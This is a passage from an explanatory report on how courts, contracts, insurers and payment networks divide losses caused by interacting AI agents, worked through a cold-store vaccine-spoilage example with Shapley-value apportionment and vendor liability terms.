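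In the cold store, B and C come closest to forming a unit because they both provide services for the same building. If the owner had bought stock counting and refrigeration as a package, a court could reasonably treat them as one unit. A is a customer that another buyer could replace. Even if all three formed a unit, the clinic would still have to show that at least one of them had caused the loss in a way that created liability.

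The EU has not adopted the group's proposal, and under the 2024 Product Liability Directive the claimant still has to establish that each maker is liable.

### When no company was at fault

Some of these doctrines apply even when the other causes are innocent, as in *Barker* or under § 27. But none makes a defendant liable merely because its innocent conduct contributed to a loss. Under concerted action, someone who did not directly cause the harm can be liable, but only if they joined in a wrong or knowingly helped with it. A claimant suing over a defective product must prove the defect as well as causation, but not carelessness.

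This requirement is easiest to defend in cases like *Summers*. The two careless hunters had created the uncertainty, so it seemed fairer for them to bear the loss than for the man they had endangered to bear it. That reasoning does not apply if A, B and C all took reasonable care. Making them pay would require a different reason, such as that they profit from the agents or can insure against the risk more cheaply than the clinic can.

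In the cold-store case, proving fault would usually solve the clinic's problem without any special rule:

- If only C was careless, C owes $900,000, because a check for goods would have saved all the vaccines.
- If only B was careless, B owes $600,000, the amount that a plain stock count would have saved.
- If only A was careless, A owes $600,000, because a careful A would still have brought orders forward once.
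- If nobody was careless, the clinic recovers nothing in negligence.

These amounts apply only if the clinic can also establish a duty of care and foreseeable harm. The principle about combined harmless acts could make some of the companies' conduct wrongful, but only if they knew or should have known what the other agents were doing.

Courts occasionally infer fault when a victim can't find out what happened. In *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's Supreme Court required the doctors and nurses who had charge of him to explain their conduct, although he could not say which of them had been careless. The ruling is unlikely to help the clinic, because it had not placed its vaccines in the care of A, B and C. The companies may also have a convincing explanation if complete logs show that every agent worked as designed.

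| Doctrine | What the claimant must prove | Fit with the cold-store case |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple sufficient causes (*Anderson*, § 27) | The defendant acted wrongfully, and its act alone would have caused the harm at the same time as another cause | Poor. Neither A's nor C's agent was enough alone. Good if C's and D's agents cut the cooling simultaneously |
| Material contribution (*Bonnington*, UKJT) | On the UKJT's approach, several wrongdoers contributed to one harm that would not have happened without their combined acts | Unnecessary, because the but-for test already works. Useful if several careless companies' agents shut down more cooling units than it took to spoil the vaccines |
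| Alternative liability (*Summers*) | Every defendant acted wrongfully, and one of them caused the harm, but the claimant cannot show which | Poor, because all three agents contributed. Good if nobody knows which of two careless companies' agents cut the cooling |
| Material increase in risk (*Fairchild*, *Barker*) | The defendant's breach increased the risk, and science cannot identify the actual cause | Poor. The logs and reruns may show the cause, and the three agents acted in different ways |
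| Market-share liability (*Sindell*) | The defendants made the same harmful product and together had a substantial market share, but the claimant cannot identify the maker | None. The clinic knows who ran the agents, and they are not interchangeable |
| Concerted action (*Bierczynski*, § 876) | A common plan, knowing help with another's wrong, or substantial help combined with the defendant's own breach | Poor, unless the companies knew about the danger and agreed to let it continue |
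| Commercial and technological unit (2019 proposal) | The companies cooperated in supplying linked parts, and at least one part caused the harm in a way that creates liability | Weak. B and C might form a unit, but the clinic still has to show a basis for liability |

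## Dividing the loss among the companies liable

If a court holds A, B and C all liable to the clinic, it still has to decide how much the clinic can collect from each company and how much each should ultimately bear. Under joint and several liability, these amounts can differ. For example, the clinic can collect the whole $900,000 from A, and A can then claim contribution from B and C. Under several liability, each company owes the clinic only its own share, so a company that pays usually has nothing to claim from the others.

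Joint and several liability doesn't make a company pay for a loss it had no part in. Lando and Schweizer (2021) point out in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* that the rule assumes all the companies caused the loss. The clinic could therefore collect $900,000 from A or C, but at most $600,000 from B, whose agent played no part in the first $300,000.

### Contribution claims

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978* lets anyone liable for damage claim contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage, even if one company is liable in negligence and another for breach of contract. The court awards an amount that is "just and equitable" given each company's responsibility for the damage. The award can range from nothing to everything the company claiming contribution paid.

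A company can also claim contribution after settling out of court. If A settled with the clinic in good faith, it would have to show that the clinic's factual allegations, if true, would have made it liable. A would not have to prove its own agent's role in the loss, but it would still have to prove that B and C were liable. A usually has two years to bring the claim, and B and C may have deleted their logs by then.

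In a building-site case published by the National Archives, a subcontractor settled with a worker who had fallen through a hole in a floor, then claimed contribution from the main contractor's insurers. The trial judge held the worker 20% responsible and each firm 40%.

The EU's Product Liability Directive also separates the victim's claim from the question of how the companies divide the loss. Under Article 12 of the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. Article 13 prevents a company from paying the victim less because someone else's conduct also contributed, although the victim's own fault can reduce the amount. If a spoilt vaccine made a patient ill and the maker of C's agent was liable, that maker would owe full compensation even if A had also been careless. Article 14 lets a company that has paid pursue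 the other companies liable under the directive, but leaves the details to national law.

There is an exception for small software firms. A manufacturer that builds another firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to recover its loss from that firm, provided the firm was a small or microenterprise when it put the software on the market. The patient can still sue the software firm.

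### Fault, causal contribution and control

Courts can base each company's share on how careless it was, how much its agent contributed to the loss, or how much control it had, and each basis requires different evidence.

| Ground | What the court compares | Evidence when the actors are agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | How far each company fell short of reasonable care | Test reports, approved settings, warnings that staff received, precautions the company rejected |
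| Causal contribution | How much loss each agent added | Complete handoff logs, and reruns with different agents missing |
| Control | What each company could have changed or stopped | Permissions, contracts, and records of who could configure or pause the agent |

Handoff logs contain little evidence of fault, because the careless decision may have been made months before the incident. Causal contribution is easier to express as a number, but measuring it requires more reruns of the incident with different combinations of agents. Three agents can be present or absent in eight combinations, only one of which happened, and ten agents have 1,024 possible combinations.

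IMDA's working group thought control could be relevant when companies divide a loss through contribution proceedings. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, argues that AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm. In the cold store, the deployers should probably bear more of the loss than the labs, which had almost no control over how the agents used the bookings.

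English courts combine these considerations but give the most weight to conduct that helped cause the damage. According to Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution*, the Court of Appeal held in *Brian Warwicker Partnership v HOK International* that other factors should play only a limited role. For example, if B deleted its logs after the vaccines spoiled, that would be serious misconduct, but it should have only a limited effect on B's share because it did not help cause the loss.

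The American *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recommends a more structured method, which first divides the damage into parts according to who caused each, then divides each part according to responsibility. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that an English court followed the same logic in *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). A bank employee tripped because the bank had neglected its forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The court valued the original injury at £53,945 and the consequences of the amputation at £112,008. The bank bore all of the first amount and 25% of the second, £81,947 in total, and the hospital trust bore the remaining £84,006.

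### The Shapley value

*Webb* was relatively simple because one injury followed the other. When agents act in a loop, there is no natural order in which to charge them for the loss. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, solves this by considering every possible order. It adds the agents one at a time, records how much each increases the loss, and averages the results. For agent i, the formula is

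share of i = sum of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum covers every group S that includes agent i. Here v(S) is the loss when only the agents in S are at work, s is the number of agents in S, and n is the total number of agents. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1.

In the cold store, A's and C's agents together cause a loss of $300,000, all three cause $900,000, and no other combination causes any. There are six possible orders:

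| Order in which the agents join | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | $900,000 |
| A, C, B | 0 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | $900,000 |
| B, C, A | $900,000 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | $300,000 | $600,000 | 0 |
| C, B, A | $900,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **$350,000** | **$200,000** | **$350,000** |

A quicker way to check this is to divide the loss into two parts. A and C split the first $300,000 equally, because it took both their agents to cause it, and all three companies split the other $600,000.

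Unlike the degrees of responsibility described earlier, these shares always add up to the loss. Companies whose agents add the same amount to every combination get equal shares, as A and C do. A company's share never rises if its agent's added losses stay the same or fall. Ferey and Dehez cite a proof by H. Peyton Young that no other formula has all three properties.

They also propose that a division is acceptable if no company or group pays less than the loss it would have caused alone, or more than the loss it added. The cold-store shares pass this test. No division can pass if C's and D's agents each send a command that would have been enough to spoil all the vaccines, because each company would have to pay at least $900,000 and the payments must add up to $900,000. The Shapley value still assigns each company $450,000.

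**Adding fault.** A court can weight the companies' shares by fault. If it considered C twice as blameworthy as A or B, C would bear two thirds of the first $300,000 and half of the other $600,000. In total, A would owe $250,000, B $150,000 and C $500,000. Applying fault percentages to the whole loss at once can make a company liable for more than its agent added. If a court put 70% of the fault on B, B would owe $630,000, although its agent added only $600,000.

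**Choosing the comparison.** Like the but-for amounts, the shares depend on what would have replaced each agent. The table assumes that nothing would have replaced A's and C's agents, and that a plain stock count would have replaced B's. That assumption suits a rule that makes companies liable simply for running their agents. In negligence, the comparison is with a careful company. A careful A would still have brought orders forward once, so C's carelessness alone would have caused a loss of $300,000. C would bear that amount plus a third of the remaining $600,000, for a total of $500,000, and A and B would bear $200,000 each. The companies' lawyers will argue about the comparison as well as the formula. The examples below use the shares from the table.

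### When B cannot pay

The difference between the two liability rules matters most when a company is insolvent. Suppose B has no money or insurance:

| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| A bears | $350,000 | $450,000 |
| B bears | nothing | nothing |
| C bears | $350,000 | $450,000 |
| Clinic recovers | $700,000 | $900,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the clinic could collect the full $900,000 from A, which would then claim $450,000 from C. A and C divide B's $200,000 equally because their own shares are equal. If C were insolvent too, A would bear the whole loss, whereas under several liability the clinic would recover only A's $350,000 share.

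Many American states mix the two rules. Texas generally makes a defendant jointly liable only if its share of responsibility is above 50%. In Illinois, the threshold for property damage is 25%. California keeps joint liability for economic losses, such as repair costs, but uses several liability for non-economic ones, such as pain. If a jury adopted the Shapley shares, A and C would each be about 39% responsible, so the clinic would recover $700,000 in Texas and the full $900,000 in Illinois or California.

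Thresholds work badly when many companies share responsibility for the agents. If the three agents involved nine companies with equal shares, each would be about 11% responsible. None would reach even the Illinois threshold, so the clinic would bear the risk that any of them could not pay. If three companies had filled all nine roles, the clinic could have recovered the same loss in full.

The *Restatement* describes another option, which spreads an unpaid share over everyone else responsible, including a careless victim. Suppose the clinic was 10% responsible because it had no temperature alarm. It would bear $90,000 of the loss, and B's share would fall to $180,000. If B couldn't pay, the clinic would bear another $22,500, and A and C would each bear another $78,750. This seems fairer than leaving the clinic with all of B's unpaid share, but it requires the court to set a percentage for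 everyone.

Under Article 8 of the EU directive, member states may use or create schemes to compensate injured people when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. These schemes should preferably not use public money.

### Incentives to take care

Dividing a loss can leave every company with too little reason to prevent it. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If team members divide their entire output among themselves, each receives only part of the benefit of working harder, so each works too little. Similarly, when companies share a loss, one that pays for a precaution bears its full cost, but the others receive part of the saving.

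The precautions discussed earlier show how this could happen in the cold store. With a 5% yearly chance of the incident and shares fixed at the Shapley percentages, each company would compare these amounts:

| Company | Yearly cost of its precaution | Total expected saving | The company's part of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | $30,000 | $11,667 |
| B | $10,000 | $30,000 | $6,667 |
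| C | $25,000 | $45,000 | $17,500 |

None of them would act, so the expected loss would remain $45,000 a year, although C could eliminate it for $25,000. Van Velthoven and van Wijck likewise note in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation* that rules giving each party a fraction of the loss tend to be inefficient when the causes are joint.

One solution is to charge each company its full but-for amount, $2.4 million in total. Each company would then have the right incentive, but the clinic would make a profit unless someone else received the extra $1.5 million. Ferey and Dehez point out that the companies would also pay more than the loss they caused together, which could seem unfair. They suggest choosing the division with the best incentives of the divisions that pass their test.

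A negligence rule offers another solution, because a company that takes due care pays nothing. William Landes and Richard Posner argued in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980) that each company will take care if it expects the others to. If A and B are careful and C is not, C alone is liable and must pay the full damages. Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz, in *Sharing Damages among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989), also found that a negligence rule can give solvent companies the right incentives, while dividing strict liability among them generally does not.

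Lando and Schweizer show that the but-for test can fail to deter harm if each company expects the others to be careless. Two factories can each prevent their pollution for $49. If one pollutes, it kills $70 worth of fish, and if both do, they kill $100 worth. When both pollute, the but-for test makes each owe only the $30 its pollution added. A factory that expects the other to pollute will therefore pollute too, since $30 is less than $49. With Shapley shares, each would owe $50, so both would stop.

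The general result is that careless companies will not settle into an inefficient pattern if their payments together cover the full loss caused by carelessness. Each company can avoid damages by taking due care, so it will be careless only if its precautions and damages together cost no more than due care would. If we add up these costs across the companies, the total cost of precautions and the loss cannot exceed the total when everyone takes due care, which is already the lowest possible.

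This answers Holmström's objection only if courts set the standard of care correctly and companies can pay their shares. Neither is certain when AI agents cause the harm. A company with only $5,000 can lose no more than that, even if its share is $200,000, so it has less reason to take care. In later work on insolvency, Kornhauser and Revesz found that neither joint nor several liability always gives better incentives.

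### The richest defendant

Critics of joint and several liability object that claimants will pursue the richest company, even if its share of the fault is small. In *Walt Disney World v Wood* (1987), a woman was injured when her fiancé rammed her car on a theme-park ride. The jury found her 14% at fault, him 85% and Disney 1%. Florida's Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of her damages. Florida has since largely abolished joint liability in negligence cases.

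If A, B and C all used the same developer's model and a court found the developer 1% responsible, the developer could owe the clinic nearly the whole loss once the other companies ran out of money. That risk might discourage developers from supplying small businesses. IMDA's group considered having one company, chosen partly for its ability to pay, compensate victims first and then recover from the others. That would pay victims sooner, but the chosen company would have to finance a long technical dispute.

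Someone has to bear the risk that a liable company is insolvent, and under several liability the victim does. Joint liability at least places that risk on companies that a court has already found liable for the same loss. A could also have asked whether B was insured before letting its agent deal with B's, whereas the clinic did not know that B's agent existed. This argument is weaker against C, whose agent only read the booking system and never dealt with B's.

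Several liability would also reward a company for putting its agent in a subsidiary with no assets, since its partners would lose nothing by dealing with the subsidiary. Under joint liability, those partners would have a reason to demand insurance or refuse to deal with the subsidiary. Some small companies would lose business as a result, including careful ones that could not afford the insurance.

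## Moving the loss by contract and insurance

The shares worked out in the previous section apply unless the companies have agreed in advance to divide the loss differently. Either company can also pay an insurer to cover its share. Neither arrangement reduces what the clinic can collect.

### How one cap changes the result

Suppose the clinic collects the whole $900,000 from A. A then claims $200,000 from B and $350,000 from C, which are their shares under the Shapley value. A's contract with B limits B's liability to $60,000 for any claim connected with the contract, including contribution claims. A has no contract with C.

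| Company | Share of the loss | Amount it finally bears |
|---|---|---|
| A | $350,000 | $490,000 |
| B | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| C | $350,000 | $350,000 |

A recovers the full amount that C, a company it never dealt with, owes it, but only 30% of what B, its own contractor, would otherwise owe it.

The English contribution statute allows this because it leaves in force contract terms that regulate or exclude contribution. The wording matters because if the cap had covered only "breach of this contract", A could have argued that a contribution claim falls outside the cap and recovered the full $200,000.

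The result also depends on whom the clinic pursues, because the cap limits only what B owes A. If the clinic collected $600,000 from B, the most B can owe it, and $300,000 from A, B would bear its full $200,000 share after all the contribution claims, assuming the cap protects only B. The clinic's choice of defendant therefore shifts $140,000 between A and B, although the clinic receives $900,000 either way.

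### What the clauses should cover

Software contracts mostly use a standard set of clauses, which work badly when other companies' agents are involved.

A warranty is a promise that something is or will be true. Suppliers often promise that a product will match its documentation, as OpenAI did in its services agreement of May 2025, since replaced by a newer version. That kind of promise would not help A, because B's agent did match its specification. A should ask for promises about the handoff instead. B could promise, for example, that "free stock" means the physical count minus a stated reserve, and that the figure will not fall by more than 10% in an hour without a person's approval. A sensible supplier would refuse to promise that its agent will never contribute to any harm.

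An indemnity needs a clear trigger. Fault is a poor trigger when every agent works as designed, so companies may instead promise to cover claims "arising from" their own software. If A and B had both promised this, each could have demanded that the other cover the clinic's claim, because it arose from both agents. To avoid this, they could name a method for dividing the loss and an expert to apply it. If they want the indemnity to cover the indemnified company's own carelessness, they should say so explicitly, because English courts and many American ones are reluctant to assume it.

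An exclusion removes a type of loss, while a cap limits the amount. An exclusion for losses involving "third-party systems" could defeat almost any claim for an interaction harm, since another company's system is usually involved. A cap should state whether it applies to indemnities and contribution claims, and whether it applies per incident or per year. With a cap of $60,000 per incident, A would argue that every early order was a separate incident, and B would argue that there was only one.

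Contracts can also let a company undo what its agent did. In an example from IMDA's working group, a company whose staff review its agents' purchases weekly could reserve the right to cancel any purchase within a week. Such a right would have protected A from paying for goods it didn't need, but the vaccines would already have spoilt by the time it cancelled.

A contract that requires a company to buy insurance should specify the amount of cover and rule out policies that exclude AI. The usual proof of insurance is a short certificate that shows the limit of cover but may not list the exclusions, so A should also ask B for the policy's endorsements, the attachments that change its standard wording.

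A contract that grants a right to see logs should specify which records each company must keep, for how long, and how quickly it must hand them over. The right should last until the deadline for contribution claims has passed. A confidentiality clause can undermine it by preventing A from showing B's logs to C or to an independent expert. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let customers request its security audit reports once a year, but those would not show what an agent did at a particular time.

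Finally, a flow-down clause requires a company to impose the same duties on its subcontractors. For an orchestrator, it should also cover any agent it brings in while a job is running. These clauses tend to fail at the first supplier large enough to refuse them. B might promise A full logs and liability up to $1 million, while B's model developer offers no logs and a cap of one year's fees. B would have to cover the difference in liability itself.

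### What vendors' terms provide

Large AI vendors' standard terms make customers responsible for what their agents do. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users of its agentic features "responsible for actions they [the agents] take". Users must also set appropriate limits and review what the agents do. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer "responsible for all activity under its account". Under xAI's enterprise terms, the customer is responsible for everything that it or its authorised users do in its accounts, which leaves the customer a little room to argue that it isn't responsible for an agent that acted without a user's instructions.

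Consumers accept similar terms. Microsoft (2025) holds people who ask its Copilot assistant to act for them "solely responsible for those Actions and any results or consequences". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also make users responsible for all actions its services take on their behalf.

These clauses bind only the vendor and its customer. If C accepted one, that would not prove that C had been careless towards the clinic or stop the clinic from suing the model developer.

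Marketplaces and platforms also limit their responsibility. Under a customer agreement on the UK government's contracts website, Microsoft accepts no liability for other publishers' products sold through its online store. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* disclaim responsibility for the outside marketplaces that sell its services. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap its total liability at $1,000 and require merchants that list products with OpenAI to indemnify the company.

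| Terms | Cap on the vendor's liability |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial | Fees from the previous 12 months |
| OpenAI, business (2025) | Payments in the 12 months before the event |
| Anthropic, consumer | Payments from the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, test versions of services | Fees from the previous 12 months or $1,000, whichever is less |
| OpenAI, merchants | $1,000 |

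If C paid its model developer $2,000 a month, a cap of 12 months' fees would limit C's claim against the developer to $24,000, less than 7% of C's $350,000 share. Anthropic's commercial cap applies even if Anthropic was negligent, and the only exception is for indemnities. OpenAI's business cap also has exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, reproduces the same exceptions from the version dated 1 January 2026.

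The indemnities that OpenAI and Anthropic give business customers would hardly help with a loss like the clinic's. They cover claims of intellectual property infringement, and both companies exclude claims that arise from combining their services with other companies' technology. Customers promise more in return; OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for example, required them to cover third parties' claims related to applications they had built on its services.

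Microsoft's terms for its online services contain the clause most relevant to the cold store. They define "High-Risk Use" as any use in which a failure of the service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. The customer must cover every claim against Microsoft arising from such a use, without a cap, even a claim that Microsoft was negligent. If C had built its cooling agent on one of these services, a court might well treat it as a high-risk use, because an error could spoil goods. C could then owe Microsoft an unlimited indemnity even though the service had worked perfectly.

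Reliable survey data on AI contracts is scarce. The website State of AI reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability and 33% offer an intellectual property indemnity, a finding it attributes to the contract-analysis firm TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre. But the site mistakenly lists Anthropic's liability cap for consumers as its cap for commercial customers, so its other figures may also be unreliable.

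### Companies that never signed anything

Agents can begin working together within seconds, before their owners could negotiate a contract. Even on a shared platform, two developers whose apps exchange data may have no contract with each other. Developers who connect apps to ChatGPT, including through MCP, accept OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, which are an agreement between each developer and OpenAI. Without a contract between the two developers, one who suffers a loss caused by the other has no warranty, indemnity or right to see logs.

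Agents could accept each other's terms automatically. As Solicitors Journal points out, the English Court of Appeal confirmed in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971) that parties can form a contract through a machine. In that case, a car park's ticket referred to conditions displayed inside, which excluded liability for injuries. The court held that the conditions came too late, because the driver had already accepted the car park's offer. If B's agent attaches a disclaimer to its answer after A's agent has placed an order, the disclaimer may also come too late. If A's agent also has its own terms, a court would have to decide whose apply.

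A shared rulebook would be simpler than separate contracts, because 100 companies would need 4,950 contracts to cover every pair, whereas each could sign the same rulebook once. Courts have long accepted that signing common rules can create a contract between the participants. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), two yacht owners had each promised a club to follow its racing rules, which required an owner who broke them to pay "all damages". One owner's yacht broke a rule and sank the other's. A statute would have limited his liability based on his yacht's size, but the House of Lords held that the two owners had a contract with each other and that he owed the full amount.

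The cold store's owner could likewise require A, B and C to sign a rulebook before their agents could use the booking system. The rulebook could divide losses by the Shapley value, require logs and insurance, and override any lower liability cap agreed between members. A would then bear $350,000 instead of $490,000. This works because the owner can refuse access to companies that don't sign, a power nobody has in what Reid and colleagues call an open environment. Card networks also rely on shared rulebooks (see the next section).

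The rulebook would not limit the clinic's claim or take away its right to sue in tort, because the clinic never signed it. By default, the clinic could not enforce the members' promises either, but the members could choose to give it that right. English law lets an outsider enforce a term meant to benefit them if the contract identifies them by name or description, such as "owners of goods stored in the building".

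They could still ask the building's owner to add a term to its contract with the clinic limiting the liability of every company that provides services there. If lawful, the limit would bind the clinic because the clinic itself had agreed to it. Shipping companies have long used similar terms, known as Himalaya clauses, to protect the firms that unload their ships.

### Legal limits on unfair terms

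Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which Singapore also applies, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. For other losses, limits on liability for negligence generally have to be reasonable, as do limits in a business's standard terms on its liability for breach of contract. When assessing a cap, a court considers what resources the company could expect to have and whether it could have bought insurance. B's $60,000 cap would be hard to defend if $1 million of cover had been cheap, and easier to defend if every insurer excluded AI.

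Even so, A might not be able to use the Act against B. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), a firm hired out an excavator with a driver, whose carelessness killed a man. His widow recovered damages from the firm, which claimed the money back from its customer under an indemnity in the hire contract. The Court of Appeal enforced the indemnity because it only determined which company bore the cost and did not affect the widow's compensation. B could make the same argument about its cap, since the clinic has already been paid.

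American courts usually enforce liability caps in contracts between businesses. California law, which governs Anthropic's commercial terms for most customers outside Europe, does not let companies limit their liability for wilful injury. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v VanLaw* (2025) that this rule covers caps as well as complete exclusions. The rule would not help A against a contractor that was merely careless.

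Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, manufacturers cannot use a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also restricted some unfair terms about data that one company imposes on another, including terms that exclude liability for gross negligence. B's stock figures might count as data, but the Act would not help A if the two companies had genuinely negotiated the cap.

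Consumers have more protection. IMDA's group worried that each company in the supply chain would disclaim responsibility until the end user bore all the risk, and asked at what point disclaimers should stop having effect. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes a term unenforceable against a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. Alice could use this rule to challenge Company Y's term that made her responsible for everything her agent did, including hacking.

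### Insurance in 2026

Until recently, many companies had insurance for AI losses without buying it specifically. A general liability policy pays for injuries and property damage for which the policyholder is liable, so it may cover those involving AI unless it excludes them. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) adds that cyber or property insurance may cover lost business, for example after a logistics platform fails. But according to Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology*, most liability policies are worded for human decision-makers and may not clearly cover a system that acts without one.

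Insurers are now removing much of this uncertainty, more often by excluding AI than by expressly covering it, as Fenwick's *End Silent AI* reports. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms and has no connection with the ISO standards body, released three optional exclusions. Carrier Management (2026) describes them:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, and for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
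- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and property damage under the part of a policy that deals with products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An agent built on a language model easily fits that definition. If A's policy included CG 40 47, A would probably have to pay the remaining $490,000 itself. The exclusion might also apply to a company that used no AI. Even if B's stock agent were an ordinary program, B's insurer could argue that the damage arose out of A's AI. Without the exclusion, A's insurer might pay the $490,000, but it could not recover the other $140,000 from B, because an insurer that takes over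 A's rights is also bound by the cap.

Some insurers go further. Berkley, for example, has an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional liability and some other policies. Carrier Management reports that the exclusion applies to any use of AI, including a policyholder's failure to identify content that someone else's AI produced. A data supplier such as B could therefore lose cover because of content it received from another company's agent.

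It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" them. In July, Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted by Carrier Management, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra to cover the risk instead. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, argued that insurers unable to exclude a risk might refuse to insure the company at all. That is a reasonable defence of optional exclusions, but a deployer that cannot buy the missing cover elsewhere remains uninsured for that risk.

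In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling specialist cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. That year another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched AIUC-1, a standard for agents that covers areas including security, safety, reliability and accountability. The company combines certification with insurance, so an insurer can use the audit results to decide whom to cover and at what price. This gives deployers a financial reason to test their agents. But an audit of one agent would probably not have revealed the cold-store loop, and a policy for underperformance might not pay out when every agent performed as specified.

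Insurers also have little experience of such losses. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited in Carrier Management, found that AI-related lawsuits rose 137% between 2024 and 2025. But most AI lawsuits so far have concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, so insurers can learn little from them about how often agents will spoil goods in a warehouse.

A larger concern is that many policyholders could suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $900,000 loss. The expected cost is $9 million a year. If the losses are independent, between 4 and 16 companies will claim in about 96% of years, so the insurer will usually pay between $3.6 million and $14.4 million. Now suppose all the companies use the same model, and a fault in it has a 1% yearly chance of causing all 1,000 losses. The expected cost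 is still $9 million a year, but the insurer pays $900 million in a year when the fault causes the losses and nothing in other years.

This worry is realistic because many agents run on a few companies' models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. An insurer could protect itself by capping its total payout for any single model failure. With a cap of $90 million in the example above, each company would receive only $90,000 towards its $900,000 loss.

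## How payment networks assign losses between firms

Companies whose agents meet for the first time usually have no contract with each other. Many of the firms behind a card payment don't either, yet they settle most disputed charges without going to court. They can do this because each firm has a contract with an adjacent firm in the payment chain, and those contracts bind the firms to the network's rules.

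### How the rules reach each firm

Suppose a customer buys $400 headphones from an online shop. Five parties take part:

- The **cardholder** is the customer.
- The **issuer** is the bank that gave her the card.
- The **merchant** is the shop.
- The **acquirer** is the bank or payment company that handles the shop's card payments.
- The **network**, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the issuer to the acquirer.

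The shop sends the card details to its acquirer, and the network passes the request to the issuer, which approves it. The issuer then pays the acquirer through the network, the acquirer pays the shop, and the issuer bills the customer. Various fees are deducted along the way.

Only five of the ten pairs among these parties have a contract: cardholder and issuer, issuer and network, network and acquirer, acquirer and merchant, and, for the sale itself, cardholder and merchant. Visa describes its rules as governing its financial institution clients, and refers merchants to their agreements with their acquirers. So Visa can take $400 from the acquirer under its rules, and the acquirer can take it from the merchant under their contract. If the merchant has gone bankrupt, the acquirer bears the loss. Acquirers therefore have good reason to vet merchants and to hold back some of the merchants'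 takings as a reserve.

### One disputed charge

The customer finds the $400 on her statement and doesn't recognise it. The dispute, called a chargeback, then goes roughly as follows:

1. She tells the issuer, which looks into her claim and credits her account, often provisionally.
2. The issuer chooses a reason code. Visa uses 10.4 for fraud in a remote purchase, for example, and 13.3 for goods that don't match their description. The issuer files the dispute through the network, which moves $400 from the acquirer to the issuer.
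3. The acquirer takes $400 from the shop, usually with a fee on top.
4. The shop either accepts this or sends evidence, such as proof of delivery to the customer's address.
5. The issuer reviews the evidence. If it accepts the evidence, the money goes back to the shop and the customer has to pay after all.
6. If the two sides still disagree, the network decides, and the loser normally pays its fee as well.

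The reason code narrows the dispute to a question that a clerk can answer from a few documents, so nobody has to work out who was careless in general. In a fraud dispute, the issuer usually bears the loss if it authenticated the customer, for instance with a code sent to her phone, and otherwise the shop usually does.

Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that sells dispute software to merchants, describes Visa's programme for monitoring fraud and disputes. Visa adds up a merchant's fraud reports and disputes and divides the total by the merchant's online sales. In the United States and the EU, the threshold is 1.5% and applies to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud and dispute records a month. Merchants with high dispute rates risk penalties, and their acquirers may drop them, so they can lose their place in the network.

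### Placing the loss on the firm that can prevent it

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. A chip produces a new code each time. American issuers generally bore counterfeit losses in shops, which gave shops little reason to buy chip terminals. On 1 October 2015, the major card networks changed who pays:

| Card copied by the criminal | Shop's terminal | Who bears the counterfeit loss |
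|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Either kind | Issuer |
| Chip | Reads only stripes | Merchant, through its acquirer |
| Chip | Reads chips | Issuer |

The networks did not force anyone to buy a terminal, and no issuer had to prove that a shop had been careless. The change seems to have reduced fraud in shops but pushed criminals toward remote fraud. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

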